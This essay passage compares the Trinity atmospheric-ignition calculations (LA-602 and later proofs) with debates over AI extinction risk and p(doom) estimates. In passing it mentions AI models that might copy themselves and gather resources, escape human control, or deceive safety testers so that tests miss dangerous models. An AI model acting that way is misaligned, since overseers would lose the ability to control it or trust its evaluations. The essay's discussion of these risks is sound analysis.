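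Hawkins briefly describes the earlier work in his volume of the official history. Although the complete history dates from 1947, he signed the preface to his volume on 6 August 1946, eight days before the date on LA-602. He writes that early in the project the scientists gave "the most careful attention" to the danger and found nitrogen the easiest nucleus in the air to ignite. Assuming the largest cross sections that theory allowed, they calculated that at a temperature of 3 MeV the reaction would fall short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was 100 times higher than the one at which they expected deuterium to ignite, and it exceeded the temperature of a fission bomb by even more.

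This is probably the closest we can get to the margin people at Los Alamos had in mind before Trinity, although Hawkins might have seen a draft of LA-602. The factor of 60 is consistent with the later 1.6 because the safety factor falls as the temperature rises.

Hawkins considered the matter settled because the electrical repulsion between nuclei was among the best understood phenomena in physics. He still allowed a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the earth, since matter can in theory turn into energy, and noted that physicists had almost no real knowledge of what makes stars explode. His history does not suggest that anyone still had doubts in 1945. It is hard to reconcile with his later remarks to Ellsberg, unless he meant only that any calculation could contain a mistake.

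### Measurements and a proof

The experiments that LA-602 called for began in the 1950s. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. For security reasons, nobody directly told Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, why the government wanted them. The measured fusion probability was lower than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Elsewhere Wiescher writes that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimate, which is true only if Wiescher means that the estimate was a safe upper limit.

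Wiescher and Langanke date the declassification of LA-602 to 1979, so few people outside the weapons laboratories could have known its argument before then. In his 1975 article, "The Ultimate Catastrophe", Dudley mainly wanted someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. He was wrong about the danger, but LA-602 ends with much the same request.

In 1976, Switkowski and colleagues published new measurements of nitrogen-nitrogen cross sections at low energies in *Nuclear Physics A*. The data suggest the cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, half the value in LA-602. Halving the cross section halves the energy gain and doubles the safety factor, so at 10 MeV the factor would rise from 1.6 to about 3.2, even before accounting for Compton scattering.

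Dudley's article seems to have prompted the recalculation, which came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the second American weapons laboratory. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, a protégé of Teller's, published a paper in *Physical Review A* on the conditions a nuclear detonation must meet to keep spreading through a layer of gas or liquid. They covered cases in which the burning material is about as hot as the radiation around it and cases in which it is much hotter. A detonation that fails one necessary condition cannot keep going, so this approach can settle the question without a full simulation of the explosion. Weaver and Wood proved that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a detonation "under any circumstances".

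They also calculated what it would take to ignite an ocean. Seawater contains about one deuterium atom for every 6,000 atoms of ordinary hydrogen. If it contained twenty times as much deuterium, a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite it. That is 400,000 times the energy of the 1961 Soviet test. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released about six times more energy than such a bomb would, but the oceans had too little deuterium to burn.

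## How writers on AI have used the story, 2008 to 2026

Writers on AI have cited the ignition scare since at least 2008, and they disagree about whether the Manhattan Project physicists set a good or bad example.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI might kill everyone, thought the Los Alamos physicists had set a good example. In June 2008 he compared LA-602 with a 1999 safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Press reports had suggested that the collider might destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director had asked a committee of physicists to respond. According to a digest that the blogger akkartik (2008) posted three days later, Yudkowsky saw LA-602 as the work of people who wanted to know the answer, and the collider review as "a work of public relations". He attributed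 the difference to pressure on scientists' funding. He argued that physicists who even raise the question now endanger their whole field, so an honest assessment requires a classified project and a paper that the public will not see for fifty years.

The wording of the two documents gives him some support. The collider physicists wrote that theory alone was enough to "exclude any safety problem at RHIC confidently", while LA-602 ends with a request for more work. But AI Impacts' late-2023 essay *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that the collider physicists' final version left out an earlier phrase calling their margin "comfortable", and that they declined to say how much risk would be acceptable.

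Secrecy is also a doubtful explanation for the difference. Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that Los Alamos could safely be candid because the military would pay for its work anyway. Trinity was also over by August 1946, so no admission could have stopped it. Secrecy also kept outsiders such as Dudley from checking the argument while LA-602 was classified.

Jason Matheny used the story as a warning. In the statement that CSET republished, he said that physicists calculated why ignition was impossible only after the test. "We should do better," he added, and he called for careful risk assessments before people use AI for missile warning, for example, or gene editing on pandemic pathogens. But Bethe had made his estimate three years before Trinity, although the only surviving full calculation dates from after the test.

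The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes the reverse mistake. He treats LA-602 as if it were written before the test, and writes that the project went ahead despite the report's inconclusive last sentence. He finds the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that "further research is needed", and released it. Häggström's account, like Matheny's, makes the physicists look more careless than they were, though he could have made much the same point with the right dates, since the experiments had not been done before Trinity either.

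The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, from July 2023, opens with Fermi's wager, then concedes that the test was "not quite as reckless" as the bet suggests, because Bethe had found ignition almost certainly impossible. Fermi's offer is an odd introduction to an article about how AI experts and professional forecasters estimate the risk of extinction, since it contained no estimate. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark asked AI companies in May 2025 to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, and said his own calculations gave a 90 percent chance of an existential threat.

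### Zhao's comparison

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Some of them added comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied from the site into *Pacing the Frontier*. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that American labs could probably coordinate with one another, and that an arms race with China was the larger threat. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and ran the test anyway, and feared that rival powers would take similarly excessive risks with AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma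 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) highlighted the comparison two days later.

In August someone replied online that Zhao had the history wrong. The physicists had exaggerated every doubtful quantity, found that the reaction would still die out, and only then continued. In this version they are a model for AI developers, who ought to exaggerate their own uncertain dangers in the same way. The reply is closer to the record than Zhao's comment, but it takes its physics from LA-602, which came a year after the test. (Zhao's oxygen should be nitrogen, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

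Trinity also gives little support to Zhao's point about rivalry. Nobody on record argued that the race with Germany justified a real risk of igniting the air, and Compton reportedly said that Nazi rule would be better than taking that risk. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test. The project does show how hard it is to stop once a race has begun, since very few of the scientists stopped when Hitler was no longer likely to get a bomb. William Saunders writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he would have wanted to stop at that point if he had joined to stop Hitler.

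### The p(doom) controversy

Six weeks after the statement, Jacob Coxon, who had signed it, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control.

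AI researchers had quoted these estimates to one another for years. They call such a figure p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people take "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control, so two people with the same number may not agree. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates from Amodei's 10 to 25 percent up to 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

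Much of the public took the figures as a warning. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It explained that inside a lab, 10 percent can express enormous uncertainty about something nobody has built before. That makes the number less precise but hardly reassuring.

### The charge of casualness

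People who invoke Fermi's bets against AI researchers seldom spell out the argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. The builders of the bomb knew that it might cause a worldwide catastrophe.
2. They joked about it.
3. The joking shows that they discounted the danger.
4. They went ahead anyway.
5. The builders of AI are doing the same.

Conant recorded the joking the day after the test, and there is no serious doubt that it happened. What the builders "knew" is less clear. They could know that Teller had raised the possibility without believing that it could happen. Bethe did not believe it, and the premise is true of Segrè and Conant only if "might" includes a fear they had been told was groundless.

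The argument is weakest where it infers from Fermi's joke that the risk was discounted. Fermi offered the bets after colleagues had studied the question and found the answer reassuring, and both Groves and Bethe thought he meant to ease the tension. People joke about things that terrify them as well as things they consider impossible, so a joke is poor evidence of how seriously anyone took the risk. If Lamont's story is true, it is fairer to criticize Fermi for frightening the guards.

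The case that the physicists were careless would be stronger without the bets. Before Trinity they had no measurement of the crucial reaction and, as far as anyone has found, no finished report on it. Everyone who checked the argument that the atmosphere would not ignite worked on the project. But the physicists had assigned Konopinski to the problem after Bethe had already dismissed it, and people who take a danger lightly don't usually do that.

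Going ahead with the test was reckless only if the physicists had poor grounds for confidence. Saunders says he would have opposed it if the evidence against ignition had been much weaker, and that a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. He judges the decision by the strength of the physicists' evidence and gives little weight to their manner.

Fermi's bets are an imperfect comparison for AI because he was flippant about an outcome that, by Bethe's account, he thought impossible. Hubinger, by contrast, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. In a September 2026 post about the controversy, the software engineer Sean Goedecke also insists that the researchers mean it. Their sincerity raises the harder question of why they continue to build something they think has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

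One answer is that a company that stops alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one, which is why so many employees asked for a way to slow down together. Others think they can lower the risk from inside. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee during the controversy. He was warning at the time of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported. Either answer may be right, but the Trinity physicists needed neither, because they thought the bomb would not ignite the air no matter who exploded it.

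### When the reassuring calculation may be wrong

The best defense of the physicists is that they had done the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this may not be enough. A scientist who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument contains no serious mistake. To get the probability that we care about, we have to add the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong:

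P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

*X* is the catastrophe, and *A* means that the argument is sound. P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(*X*|not *A*) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, we put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

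One chance in a thousand is a fairly mild assumption. Ord and his colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Their most relevant example is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that its Los Alamos designers tested in 1954, eight years after LA-602. The designers, who were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high, expected it to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

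For Trinity, Bethe's "simply impossible" makes the first term zero but doesn't change the second. If his argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the total risk would stay below Compton's three in a million only if a flaw carried less than a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance may well have been that low, because most mistakes in the calculation would have been harmless. Even if the estimate of the heat required had been off by a factor of a thousand, the bomb would still have been far too weak. But nobody could have derived the chance of catastrophe given a flaw from the physics, because it depends on what the physics left out.

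Independent arguments help because all of them have to fail before there is any danger. According to Hawkins, the physicists had two arguments before the test. The bomb was not hot enough to start the reaction, and the reaction would not have sustained itself even at a much higher temperature. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and the two were fully independent, the chance of both being wrong would be one in a million. But the same group worked out both from the same nuclear theory, so they were not fully independent and the chance would be higher.

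One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since even a proof that dropping a pencil is safe could be wrong. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. Teller had described a plausible way for a bomb to do it. Another objection is that a mistake could equally mean the risk is lower than the report's estimate. This is true of most estimates, but when an estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower.

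For the same reason, the formula can add little to the debate about p(doom). Someone who already puts the risk at 10 percent might have to raise it to 10.001 percent. The formula matters much more when a company argues that a particular model is safe. Häggström points out that safety tests are informative only if the model is not deceiving the testers, and that some models may soon be able to do so. The chance of such a flaw is far higher than one in a thousand, and it could hide the most dangerous models.

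### Risks that nobody can calculate

The main difference between the two cases is that physicists could use nuclear theory to calculate an answer to the ignition question, and it was close to zero. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, no comparable theory of intelligence, and no experience of anything more capable than all humans. In a survey the essay cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The lower figure is more than 16,000 times Compton's threshold.

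Leo Gao, another OpenAI signatory of the July statement, compared a coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His comparison is closer than Zhao's to Teller's worry, because in both cases a process might feed itself, depending on whether the gains exceed the losses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could write equations for the gains and losses, but nobody can yet calculate a safety factor for AI research.

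People who want AI companies to slow down say this calls for more caution than at Trinity. They argue that if the physicists needed a calculation before proceeding, developers who have none, and whose own guesses of the risk are in double digits, have a much weaker case for going ahead. Häggström says developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

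Those who think fears about AI are exaggerated can draw a different lesson, that a p(doom) of 10 percent might be no better founded than Teller's first figures. Teller's alarm also sounded plausible until Bethe did the calculations, and the scientists then "mostly stopped worrying about it", as *On AI Doom* puts it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, calls any such estimate a wild guess, though he is also guessing when he says that doom from AI is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

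The skeptics are right that an estimate without a calculation deserves little trust, but this applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Teller's alarm faded because Bethe gave specific reasons why the reaction would fail. Until somebody can do the same for advanced AI, the ignition scare is no reason to expect the alarm about AI to prove false too.

Bethe's answer also covered every fission bomb of similar power, whereas AI companies face the question again with each more capable model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he might accept a 2 percent risk of extinction in return for everything AI could teach us. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because the risks add up. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below 50 percent.
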